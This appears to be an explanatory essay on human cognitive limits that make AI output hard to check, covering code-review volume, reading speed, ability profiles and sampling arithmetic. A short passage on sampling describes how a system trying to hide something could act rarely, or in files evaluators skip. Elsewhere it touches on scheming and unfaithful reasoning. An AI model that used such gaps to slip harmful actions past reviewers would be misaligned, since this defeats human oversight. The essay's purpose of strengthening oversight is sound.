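# Human cognitive limits that AI can exceed, and what each means for checking AI work

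## What a person does when checking AI work

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what an AI system does and being able to reject, correct or stop it. An evaluator is the person who judges whether an output or action is correct and acceptable. Evaluators read at a limited speed, hold few things in mind at once, tire, and know only some fields well. Each of these is a cognitive bottleneck, a mental limit on how much or how well a person can check. AI systems have different limits, and where those are much looser, they can produce work that a person struggles to check.

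Software engineers met this problem early because AI already writes much of their code. Doximity's *How I Stopped Dreading 9000-Line PRs and Remain the Engineer* (2026), by Edward Anderson, describes the displeasure of opening a pull request that adds 9,000 lines and deletes almost 2,000. A pull request is a proposed change that usually needs somebody's approval before it joins the shared code. An AI agent might write one that size overnight for a medical-records service and, around line 6,200, remove the check that stops one clinic from exporting another clinic's patient records. The tests pass because none of them covers that export. To catch the mistake, the engineer reviewing the request has to read thousands of lines with nothing wrong in them, notice that the check is gone, know what it was for, and then send back work that looks finished.

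### Language models and agents

The agent in this example runs on a language model, a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a text. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass, and in an ordinary language model it produces one token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again, so writing a 300-word page takes about 400 forward passes. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An evaluator can often read it, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that it may not reflect what drove the model's actions.

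A basic chatbot returns one output for each query, while an agent uses tools and acts on its own over many steps. For example, it may open files, edit them, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. This gives the evaluator more to check, since an agent can reach a correct result by an unacceptable route, such as by deleting a file that somebody else needed. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a person following a run properly would have to keep up with a fast stream of information that includes the agent's chain of thought, its tool choices and inputs, its plans, its exchanges with other components and the content it produces.

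### Where human judgement comes in

Developers first rely on human judgement during training, when people compare a model's answers and mark the better one. Training then makes similar answers more likely, so the model learns whatever the evaluators reward, including answers they prefer by mistake. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of judges who rate a model's code but cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. If those judges favour code that looks tidy, training will produce tidy-looking code that may not run.

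Training a model on human approval removes the errors that people notice, so anyone who checks its work later is left with the ones people miss. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) therefore expect the remaining errors to be concentrated where human review is weakest. They infer this from how training works and don't estimate the size of the effect, but their argument is a reason to distrust any estimate of an evaluator's skill that is based on catching other people's mistakes.

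After release, people supervise the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as monitoring what the system does and intervening when necessary, and judges its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. How much checking a system needs is hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports two systems that differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when they worked alone, yet people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to bring both up to 76% reliability.

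### When checking is easier than producing

Oversight of this kind depends on the hope that checking work is easier than producing it. This is clearly true of some work, such as sudoku, one of the first examples in Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*. Filling in a hard grid can take an hour of trial and error, but checking a full one only requires confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify efficiently, and P is the class of problems it can also solve efficiently. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes differ. Scientific American's *The Math Mystery That Connects Sudoku, Flight Schedules and Protein Folding* describes this as the question of whether the gap between finding and verifying solutions is real or illusory.

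Code review used to benefit from a practical version of this gap. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) explains that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept up without anybody planning for it. Reading a change may still be easier for a person than writing it would have been, but agents now write code faster than people can read it, so review no longer keeps up on its own.

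A sudoku is easy to check partly because its rules fully define a right answer and everything needed to apply them is on the page. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with such clear criteria crisp, and tasks without them fuzzy. People can still do some fuzzy tasks well, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, without being able to define one. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement on them is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues' main example is the argument that a new AI system is safe.

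They imagine an agent that has written ten research papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming, that is, not secretly pursuing its own objective. An evaluator checks the papers one by one and finds no mistake. But all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, and none of them states it. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. If the odds of scheming start out even and each paper halves them, ten independent papers bring the probability down to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers carry no information and the odds stay even. The probability of scheming is then 0.1 × 0.5 plus 0.9 × 0.001, or about 5%, some fifty times higher. Checking the individual papers more carefully won't reveal this problem, because it lies in the unstated assumption.

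The overnight code change falls between the sudoku and the safety argument, because tests make only part of it crisp. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they check agents. Several of them treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, and one said that with guaranteed tests nobody would need to look at the code. That may be so, but somebody would still have to judge whether the tests capture everything people want from the program, which is a fuzzy question. The missing check on patient exports got through at this step.

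Scalable oversight methods are meant to let evaluators judge work that they could not judge unaided, usually with AI help. *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. A method might split a hard question into easier ones, or have two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. How much these methods can help is an open question. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith finds it hard to see how scalable oversight would enable average online crowdworkers to assess new research in string theory.

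### Four conditions for catching an error

An evaluator catches an error only if four things happen in turn, and different human limits act on each.

| Factor | What has to happen | Human limits that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| s | The evaluator examines the faulty part | Reading speed; how many agents one person can follow |
| u | The evaluator can understand why it is wrong | Knowledge; how many reasoning steps a person can follow; working memory, the small store that holds information in mind during use |
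| n | The evaluator notices it during this check | Alertness, which drops over time and when errors are rare |
| r | The evaluator rejects it | Undue trust in the machine; fatigue from repeated decisions |

If each letter stands for the probability of its condition, then

P(catch) = s × u × n × r

Each factor is conditional on those before it, so u is the share of *examined* faults that the evaluator could understand, n is the share of those that she notices, and r is the share of noticed faults that she rejects. The formula is therefore the chain rule of probability and does not assume that the four factors are independent. If every factor is 0.8, the product is 0.41, so an evaluator who does well at each step still misses more than half of the errors. The product also cannot exceed its smallest factor, so someone who sees a tenth of the faulty parts catches at most a tenth of the faults,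 however expert and alert she is.

The first factor, s, depends on coverage, the share of an AI system's output that an evaluator examines. If errors are spread evenly across the output, s equals coverage, and it is higher if the evaluator can guess where errors are likely to be. High coverage is becoming harder to maintain. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that over a year at Meta, lines of code per change rose by 106% and changes per developer by 51%. Each developer was therefore producing roughly three times as much code, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

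One response is to ration human attention by risk. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) explains that this Anthropic team has AI reviewers look at every pull request, and a classifier then determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Between June and September 2026, the team more than doubled the number of changes it merged, while the share it later had to undo fell by over 40%. This is encouraging, but teams undo only the changes whose faults somebody notices, and a dropped permission check can go unnoticed for a long time.

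High coverage does not guarantee understanding. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had been new to a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit". Here s was 1, but u is unknown. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, and confidence is a loose measure of comprehension, but the result fits the interviewed developers' accounts of feeling distant from code they had not written.

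The third factor, noticing, concerns errors that the evaluator would recognise at once if someone pointed them out. AISI expects this to be difficult for people who audit AI systems for sabotage, because nearly everything they review will be fine. Developers make noticing harder by skimming, which several described in the interviews as their normal way of coping with volume. When time is fixed, skimming can raise one factor while lowering another. An engineer who reads twice as fast may raise s from 0.4 to 0.8, but if n falls from 0.8 to 0.4, she catches no more errors than before.

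A person can doubt a piece of work and still approve it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) names two causes, automation bias and decision fatigue. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. In decision fatigue, repeated requests for approval, such as the permission prompts in coding tools, reduce scrutiny until the person approves by reflex. The evaluator also needs an effective way to act, and an engineer who notices a missing check after the records have been released is too late to prevent the release. According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work.

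### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

The formula takes for granted that there is an error to catch. Quite often people disagree about that, and a second list of difficulties helps to keep the two situations apart. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from the AI Security Institute, argue that human judgement enters every stage of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want: choosing training data, expressing preferences, auditing models and overseeing them at work. They name five bottlenecks:

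- judgement that is biased and shifts with the context
- values that are plural, in that people hold different ones, and contested
- limits on attention and on throughput, the amount of work a person can get through
- weakness at counterfactual reasoning
- verification that reaches only as far as the evaluator's expertise

Three of these are limits of capacity, which more time, memory and knowledge would overcome, at least in principle. Limited attention and throughput lower s and n. Weak counterfactual reasoning and a lack of expertise both lower u. Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would happen, or would have happened, under other conditions, such as what the export code does when a clinic sends a request that no test includes.

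Plural and contested values fail that test. Suppose the agent had kept the permission check but made the export available to insurers because the company's instructions allowed it. Two engineers could read and understand every line, miss nothing, and still disagree about whether to approve the change. One might object because patients never expected this, while the other might approve because the law permits it. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a research workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, likewise separates the question of what AI should be aligned to from the question of how weaker supervisors can oversee stronger systems.

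Biased and context-sensitive judgement is harder to classify. If an evaluator prefers the longer of two answers only because it is longer, she has made a mistake that she might well admit, and the bias counts as a limit on checking. If her preference changes with the wording of the question, she may have had no settled view. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues note that people can be wrong about what their own values imply, especially under time pressure or without expertise, and that better conditions can correct this. But an action that nobody would endorse even under the best conditions is, by definition, not in line with human values. A faster reader or a more knowledgeable machine could in principle take over the search for the missing permission check, but people would still have to decide whether insurers should have the records.

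## How human and model abilities are compared

To find out where models exceed the people who check them, researchers have to measure the same abilities in both. Psychologists have measured human abilities for over a century, mostly with batteries of short tests such as repeating digits, defining words or spotting what is missing from a picture. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, but the correlation is stronger between some tests than others. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits can probably repeat a long string of letters too, but her vocabulary is harder to predict. Factor analysis, a statistical method, uses these correlations to group tests, on the assumption that tests on which the same people do well draw on the same ability.

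The leading theory of abilities to come out of this work is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which almost all the major intelligence tests now follow. It has three levels. The lowest contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction (working out a rule from examples) and scanning a picture for a target. The middle level contains broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and processing speed. The top level is a single factor of general intelligence, which reflects that people who are good at one broad ability tend to be good at the others.

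### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it divides these abilities into ten domains worth ten points each. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, using tasks adapted from human tests.

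| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's total also appears as 58%, because *A Definition of AGI* scores working memory at 5 points in its summary, although the four parts it lists add up to 4. With 4 points, the domains sum to 57%, the figure on the paper's website. In August 2026 that site still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the table shows results as of 2025.

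Some of the low scores are misleading for anyone interested in oversight. Both models got full marks for working memory of text, but text is worth only two of the domain's ten points. The six points GPT-5 lost were for sounds, images and tasks that combine them. On speed, each model earned one point for reading, one for writing and one for arithmetic, and none on the other seven tests, which include reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. Both models scored zero for memory storage because they don't retain new knowledge between sessions.

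The scale also stops at human level, so a model that reads a thousand times faster than a person earns the same point as one that reads at human speed. The scores show where AI falls short of people but don't measure how far it exceeds them, which an evaluator would need to know.

Other tests cover newer models and go further beyond the human range. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) first gave six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test. All six scored above the 99th percentile of people in working memory, but five scored below the 1st percentile in perceptual reasoning, which involves puzzles with shapes and pictures.

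Scores that high bunch together at the top of the scale, so the team wrote harder versions of the tests. The longest Wechsler strings have eight or nine items, while the new ones have up to 1,600. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got every item right on all four working-memory tests, but only about 80% on two of the three visual ones. The team compared models only with each other on these harder tests, so we can't tell from the 80% whether a person would do better.

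Two other studies also found uneven profiles. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that semantic memory (knowledge of facts) and language were among every system's strongest abilities, and action planning was among the weakest. *AwarenessBench* (2026) found that leading models match or beat people on many functions but lag in self-awareness and in metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Average scores across functions ranged over about 45 points among the models and 9 among the groups of people, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

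### Why an average can mislead

A total lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. Suppose one system scores 50 on each of two abilities, and another scores 90 and 10. Both have an arithmetic mean of 50. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, is 50 for the first system, √(50 × 50), but 30 for the second, √(90 × 10). Scores of 100 and 0 would also have an arithmetic mean of 50, but their geometric mean would be 0.

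The choice of mean depends on whether one ability can substitute for another, and in checking it often can't. An evaluator with 0.8 on each of the four factors in P(catch) catches 41% of errors, while one with 1.0 on three factors and 0.2 on the fourth has the same arithmetic mean but catches only 20%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence works in a similar way, because reasoning depends on working memory, and learning on durable long-term memory. His alternative to the simple average uses the generalised mean, which for k scores is

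M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₖ^p) / k]^(1/p)

M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and becomes the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Lower values of p give weak scores more weight, until at minus infinity only the worst score counts. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

The zero for memory storage causes most of GPT-5's fall. A true zero makes M(p) zero for any p of 0 or less, which is half of the range. Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks so that the formula still works, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A floor of 1% would have given 39%, so the size of the penalty depends partly on an arbitrary constant. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%,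 but there is no particular reason for percentages on two unrelated scales to agree.

The objection is sound, though, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept it. They warn that a system with a total of 90% but a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. The profile is much more useful for oversight, because the total includes abilities like keeping a musical beat, which has no bearing on whether an engineer can follow a model's code.

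### Google DeepMind's protocol

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes building such profiles by comparing models directly with people. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

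Researchers following the protocol first test a system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private because a model trained on the answers could repeat them without having the ability. The tasks vary in difficulty and format, since a quirk of format can raise or lower a score. An independent party audits the tasks and the results.

Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education.

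The last step is to work out, for each faculty, what share of these people the system outperforms. If a model beats 990 of 1,000 adults at reasoning and 400 at executive functions, it is at the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 40th for executive functions. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the median on any faculty to struggle with at least some real-world work. They also want researchers to report the uncertainty of each estimate, partly because a model's answers to the same task can vary widely between runs.

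Speed is not one of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues regard it as partly cognitive, since a good strategy saves time, but it also depends on hardware and network connections. They recommend measuring it separately on every kind of task. This is reasonable for describing a mind, but someone checking a model's work has to handle its output at whatever speed it arrives, so a percentile profile alone would leave out a large part of the problem.

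The protocol also needs tests that did not exist when it came out. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) lists learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the largest gaps in available tests. To fill these gaps, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests.

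*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes the entry that won the contest's executive-functions track, a set of simple games whose rules or goals change partway through. In one run, the model Claude Haiku wrote that starting to build a farm had been a mistake, then kept building it. All five human testers found the harder set of games easy, but five people are far from a representative sample, and zxsimon doubts that scores on the games predict how well a model does real work. The contest asked for separate tests, and no complete profile of a real system seems to have followed. Burnell and colleagues show three profiles, all of hypothetical systems.

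### What a human test measures in a model

A test designed for people can measure something else in a model. In a digit-span test, a person hears some digits and then repeats them from memory. When a model takes the test, the digits usually remain in its context window, so it can pass by copying them. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not treat such scores as estimates of memory capacity.

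Models can show a familiar human weakness for a different reason. Hou and colleagues tested 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. One task presents a series of letters and asks whether each matches the letter two places back. Both people and models are more likely to say yes wrongly when a letter matches one at a nearby position, such as three places back. But the models also said yes to 33% of ordinary letters that did not match, compared with 7% for people. A researcher who looked only for the human pattern would find it but miss these other errors.

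A deeper problem is that human ability categories may not apply to models. A person's score on one working-memory test is informative because it helps predict their scores on others. Hou and colleagues grouped their tasks into human categories such as working memory and metacognition, but these groups did not reliably beat random ones at predicting the scores of model families left out of the analysis. The test was limited, since each group had only two or three tasks and 51 of the 54 models answered without reasoning first. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any domain score for a model, including those in the table above. To find out whether an agent can review medical-records software, it is safer to test it on that task than to infer the answer from its working-memory score.

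Comparisons of ability also don't measure how similar a model's judgements are to a person's. *CogGym* (2026) covers 50 models and 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning. On the text experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in human answers, while the agreement between two halves of the human sample was 93%. If models' mistakes differ from people's as much as their judgements do, an evaluator's sense of where a colleague would make mistakes will be a poor guide to where an AI makes them. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments did not involve checking anyone's work.

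### Tools and expertise

Models increasingly come with tools such as search engines and code interpreters, and it is not obvious whether a test should allow them. If a model can look up a historical date, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system, because that is what people will use, and they prefer to give the human sample the same tools.

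For oversight, the relevant comparison is between an agent and a person who has notes, software and time, because nobody reviews a 9,000-line change from memory. A person can compare two 1,600-digit strings on paper while holding only a few digits in mind, but at one digit a second this takes about 27 minutes. In this case, the tools make time the limit instead of memory. They help less when the person has to connect two distant details and doesn't know in advance which ones to write down.

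The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. Suppose that one adult in 10,000 can check proofs in some branch of mathematics. A random sample of 1,000 adults has about a 90% chance of including none of them. A model could outperform everyone in the sample and still be less expert than the specialist who checks its proofs. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and say that even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny.

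The specialist's advantage, however, is mostly in knowledge. She probably reads about as fast as other educated adults, and her attention drifts too. A sample of ordinary people therefore fairly shows how she compares with the model on reading speed and attention, and her expertise will not help her match it on either.

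## Reading speed and the volume of AI output

How much AI output an evaluator can check depends first on how fast they can read. Models write many times faster than anyone reads, and developers can run many copies at once.

### How fast people read

A reader's eyes stop four or five times a second, take in seven or eight letters clearly at each stop, and then jump ahead. Brysbaert, in *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), repeats a rough calculation based on these figures. Four stops a second at seven letters each gives 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words if each word takes up five letters and a space.

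Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300, according to Brysbaert's analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. That average is lower than the 300 that textbooks had long given as the normal speed. Many of the experiments behind the textbook number used short or easy passages. People who read English as a second language are slower.

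Reading much faster means skipping text or shortening the eyes' pauses, and both reduce understanding. The reading researcher Carver presented 100-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 words a minute and tested how well people understood them. Understanding fell as the speed rose. But the number of ideas people took in per minute kept rising until the speed reached about 300 words a minute, because up to that point the extra text made up for the poorer understanding.

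Even 300 words a minute is probably too fast for an evaluator. Carver's measure rates a reader who absorbs 70% of a long text above one who absorbs 95% of a text two-thirds as long, but the error may be in the 30% that the first reader missed. Carver gave lower speeds for more careful reading, at 200 words a minute to learn a text well enough for a multiple-choice test and 138 to memorise it. Brysbaert doubts that people have separate "gears" like these, and finds evidence only for a difference between reading a text and scanning it for a word.

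Some old reading tests come closer to checking, because they asked people to find a word that spoiled the sense of a paragraph. In one example, someone goes to town for shoes and then remembers that he forgot to go to the flower shop to get them. Students read easy paragraphs at about 309 words a minute. On the Michigan test, which used harder paragraphs, they read 212 words a minute, and on the Minnesota test they averaged 154 in 1928 and 130 in 1978. The psychologist Tinker objected to the harder tests as measures of reading speed because people had to slow down to notice the errors. People overseeing AI work have to slow down for the same reason, which makes these tests more relevant to oversight. Code and proofs probably take longer to check, since a mistake in them can depend on something many pages away.

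### The estimate of ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second, whether they are reading or doing something else. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely options.

The first example is typing. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Each character carries about one bit of information, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits a second.

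Slow fingers could explain this result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people take in information first and act on it later. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits a second. In memory contests, the rates were about 5 bits a second for strings of binary digits and 18 for the order of a pack of cards. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives a range of about 5 to 20 bits a second for all the measurements.

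By the same conversion, someone reading 238 words a minute, at five characters a word, takes in about 20 bits a second, the top of that range, if she takes in every letter. She can read this fast only because the text is predictable. Typists, for example, slow down sharply when copying random characters. This may be a problem for checking, because an error is usually something the reader did not predict, and she may see the word she expected instead of the one on the page.

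Zheng and Meister defend the figure of 10 bits a second against the common objection that a single glance seems to contain far more. They argue that the detail is largely an illusion. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and we don't notice because we can look at any spot we wonder about. They also consider photographic memory, for which the evidence is weak. Anyone who could memorise a page at a glance would win every memory contest, but the champions stay near 10 bits a second.

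A harder objection to answer is that the brain might unconsciously store much more than people can report. Zheng and Meister concede that nobody can rule this out in general, because experimenters can only find out what a brain has stored through behaviour, which is itself slow. This matters less for oversight, since an evaluator can't reject work based on information her brain has stored but she can't access.

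The number of bits also depends on which alternatives the analyst counts, which I think is a more important limitation here. If the analyst counts only approval and rejection, a decision on a 9,000-line change is a single bit, even if it takes all day.

 The estimate is therefore a better guide to how fast people take in text than to how long a judgement takes.

If the limit is in the brain rather than the eyes or fingers, faster displays won't remove it. Meister told Scientific American that even a direct link between brain and computer would carry information no faster than a telephone call. Software can still help by choosing what to show the reader.

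A slow evaluator also limits training. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats human feedback as a channel of limited capacity. In the simplest case, a person wants one of M equally likely things, and her feedback conveys at most C bits about which. The chance that the model picks the wrong one is then at least

1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With about a million possibilities (log₂ M = 20) and 10 bits of feedback, the model is wrong at least 45% of the time. Cao concludes that adding more labels cannot push the error rate below this bound while the capacity C stays fixed. But if further labels convey something new about what the person wants, C rises and the bound falls. The result applies best to large numbers of hurried judgements that all miss the same thing.

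### How fast models write

Developers measure a model's output speed in tokens per second. At three quarters of a word per token, a reading speed of 238 words a minute is about 317 tokens a minute, or about 5.3 a second. The table compares this with the output speeds of several models from 2026.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 45–49 | about 9 |
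| Claude Opus 5, ordinary | 53 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, ordinary | 62 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ordinary | 78 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, specialised chips | up to 750 | about 140 |
| Kimi K2.6, specialised chips | 981 | about 185 |

The first and third rows come from *GPT-6 Astra* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, both by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Both models now have successors. The figures for Opus and DeepSeek are from *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. According to its *Comparison of Models*, Artificial Analysis divides the number of tokens by the total time of the request, including the wait for the first token. Once the text starts, it therefore arrives somewhat faster than these speeds suggest.

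The last two rows use chips from Cerebras, which designs hardware for running models quickly. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives the 750 figure and describes it as up to 14 times the standard speed. Hong, in the Korean outlet DigitalToday, reports the 981 figure. OpenAI first offered Ultrafast mode to a few customers in August 2026, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* now lists an Ultrafast mode for all users of that model.

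Paid fast modes on ordinary services fall between these extremes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises up to 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces text about 19 times as fast as a person can read it.

A finished answer can take longer to appear than a model's peak speed suggests. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* reports that Kimi K2.6 took 5.6 seconds to complete a 500-token response on the Cerebras service. That works out to 89 tokens a second, which is still 17 times reading speed. The rate is below the peak presumably because the model reasons before it answers.

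A model's reasoning is a large part of what an evaluator could read. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra takes an average of 19.2 minutes on each task in Artificial Analysis' main set of tests. At 45 tokens a second, it would produce about 52,000 tokens per task, which would take a person two and three-quarter hours to read. If the final answer is 2,000 tokens long, an evaluator can read it in about six minutes, but it is only 4% of the output. An evaluator who reads only the answer may be able to judge it, but not how the model reached it.

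Running copies in parallel widens the gap. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of subagents and sometimes more than a thousand. If a thousand of them each wrote 50 tokens a second, a person would need about 158 hours, or about four working weeks, to read one minute of their output.

### How long it takes to read everything

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and released it in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so nobody has to read it all to know that it is correct.

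If somebody had to read all 17 million lines at five seconds each, it would take about 23,600 hours, or nearly 12 years at 2,000 working hours a year. A shorter version, which Rubinstein also checked in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), has 76,000 lines and would take about 106 hours. Five seconds is enough to read about 20 words at normal speed, with no time to stop and think. At a minute a line, the short version would take more than seven months of full-time work and the long one about 140 years.

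Most AI output is much shorter than this, but it rarely comes with a program that can check every step. At five seconds a line, the 9,000 added lines in the overnight pull request would take 12.5 hours to read. An engineer who started at the top would need more than eight and a half hours to reach the missing permission check, around line 6,200.

### What sampling can and cannot find

The usual answer to too much output is to check a random sample. If a share q of all items is faulty, each randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − q, and m of them are all sound with probability (1 − q)^m. The chance that the sample includes at least one faulty item is therefore

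1 − (1 − q)^m

If 1 in 1,000 items is faulty, a reviewer needs to check about 3,000 random items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is three divided by the fault rate. If a reviewer checks 300 random items and finds no faults, the fault rate is probably below 1%.

Sampling is efficient because the number of items an evaluator needs to check barely depends on the total. Three thousand are enough whether the system has produced a hundred thousand or a hundred million, provided she recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only half of them, she needs about 6,000 items.

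Checking a random sample works well when faults are frequent enough for their rate to matter, such as spelling mistakes in product descriptions, but badly when a single fault is enough to do the harm. The chance of finding one faulty item equals the share of items in the sample, so an engineer who reads 900 random lines of the 9,000-line pull request has a 10% chance of reaching the line with the missing check. To get to 95%, she would have to read 8,550 lines. A sample of 3,000 lines from the long Riemann proof would have about a 1 in 5,700 chance of including a single bad line.

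Sampling can also fail when faults are clustered. Suppose 100 agents each produce 100 items, and everything from one agent is wrong, so 1% of all items are faulty. If an evaluator checked 300 items drawn at random from the whole output, she would find a faulty one about 95% of the time. But she might find it easier to read everything from three of the agents. She would still check 300 items, with only a 3% chance of including the faulty agent.

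Other faults are visible only when someone compares two items, such as two functions that each rely on the other to check permissions. An evaluator who reads a random tenth of the code has about a 1% chance of reading both functions.

Checking a sample is less reliable when the system is trying to hide something. Random sampling stops the system from predicting which items people will check, but it could still do its damage in one action out of a million and have a good chance of escaping detection. If evaluators sample predictably, for example by always skipping changes to test files, the system could do the damage in those files.

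Evaluators can do better than random sampling if they know where faults are likely. If a tenth of the changes contain 80% of the faults, reading that tenth raises s, the chance of examining the faulty part, from 0.1 to 0.8. But their idea of where faults occur may be out of date, and they won't find out unless they also check some of the rest at random.

### Code review queues

Houck found that each developer at Meta was producing about three times as much code as a year earlier. Engineers with the same hours for review would have to leave two thirds of it unread or read three times as fast. Someone who starts at 238 words a minute would have to reach 714, which is faster than the 650 Carver gave for scanning a page for a single word.

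People could spend more time on review, since agents now do much of the writing. An engineer who used to write code for four hours a day and review it for one could handle three times as much output by reviewing for three hours, and still have time left over. But if output tripled again, she would need nine hours of review a day.

Delays grow well before reviewers run out of time. Suppose a team can review ten changes a day on average, and both the arrivals and the time each review takes vary at random. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from submission to decision is 1 / (10 − a) days, where a is the average number of changes that arrive per day. That is half a day when eight changes arrive per day, one day at nine, and two days at 9.5. Above ten, the backlog keeps growing. Houck's finding that Meta reviewed a smaller share of changes within 24 hours is consistent with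 this, though a queue can slow down for other reasons, such as changes that are harder to understand.

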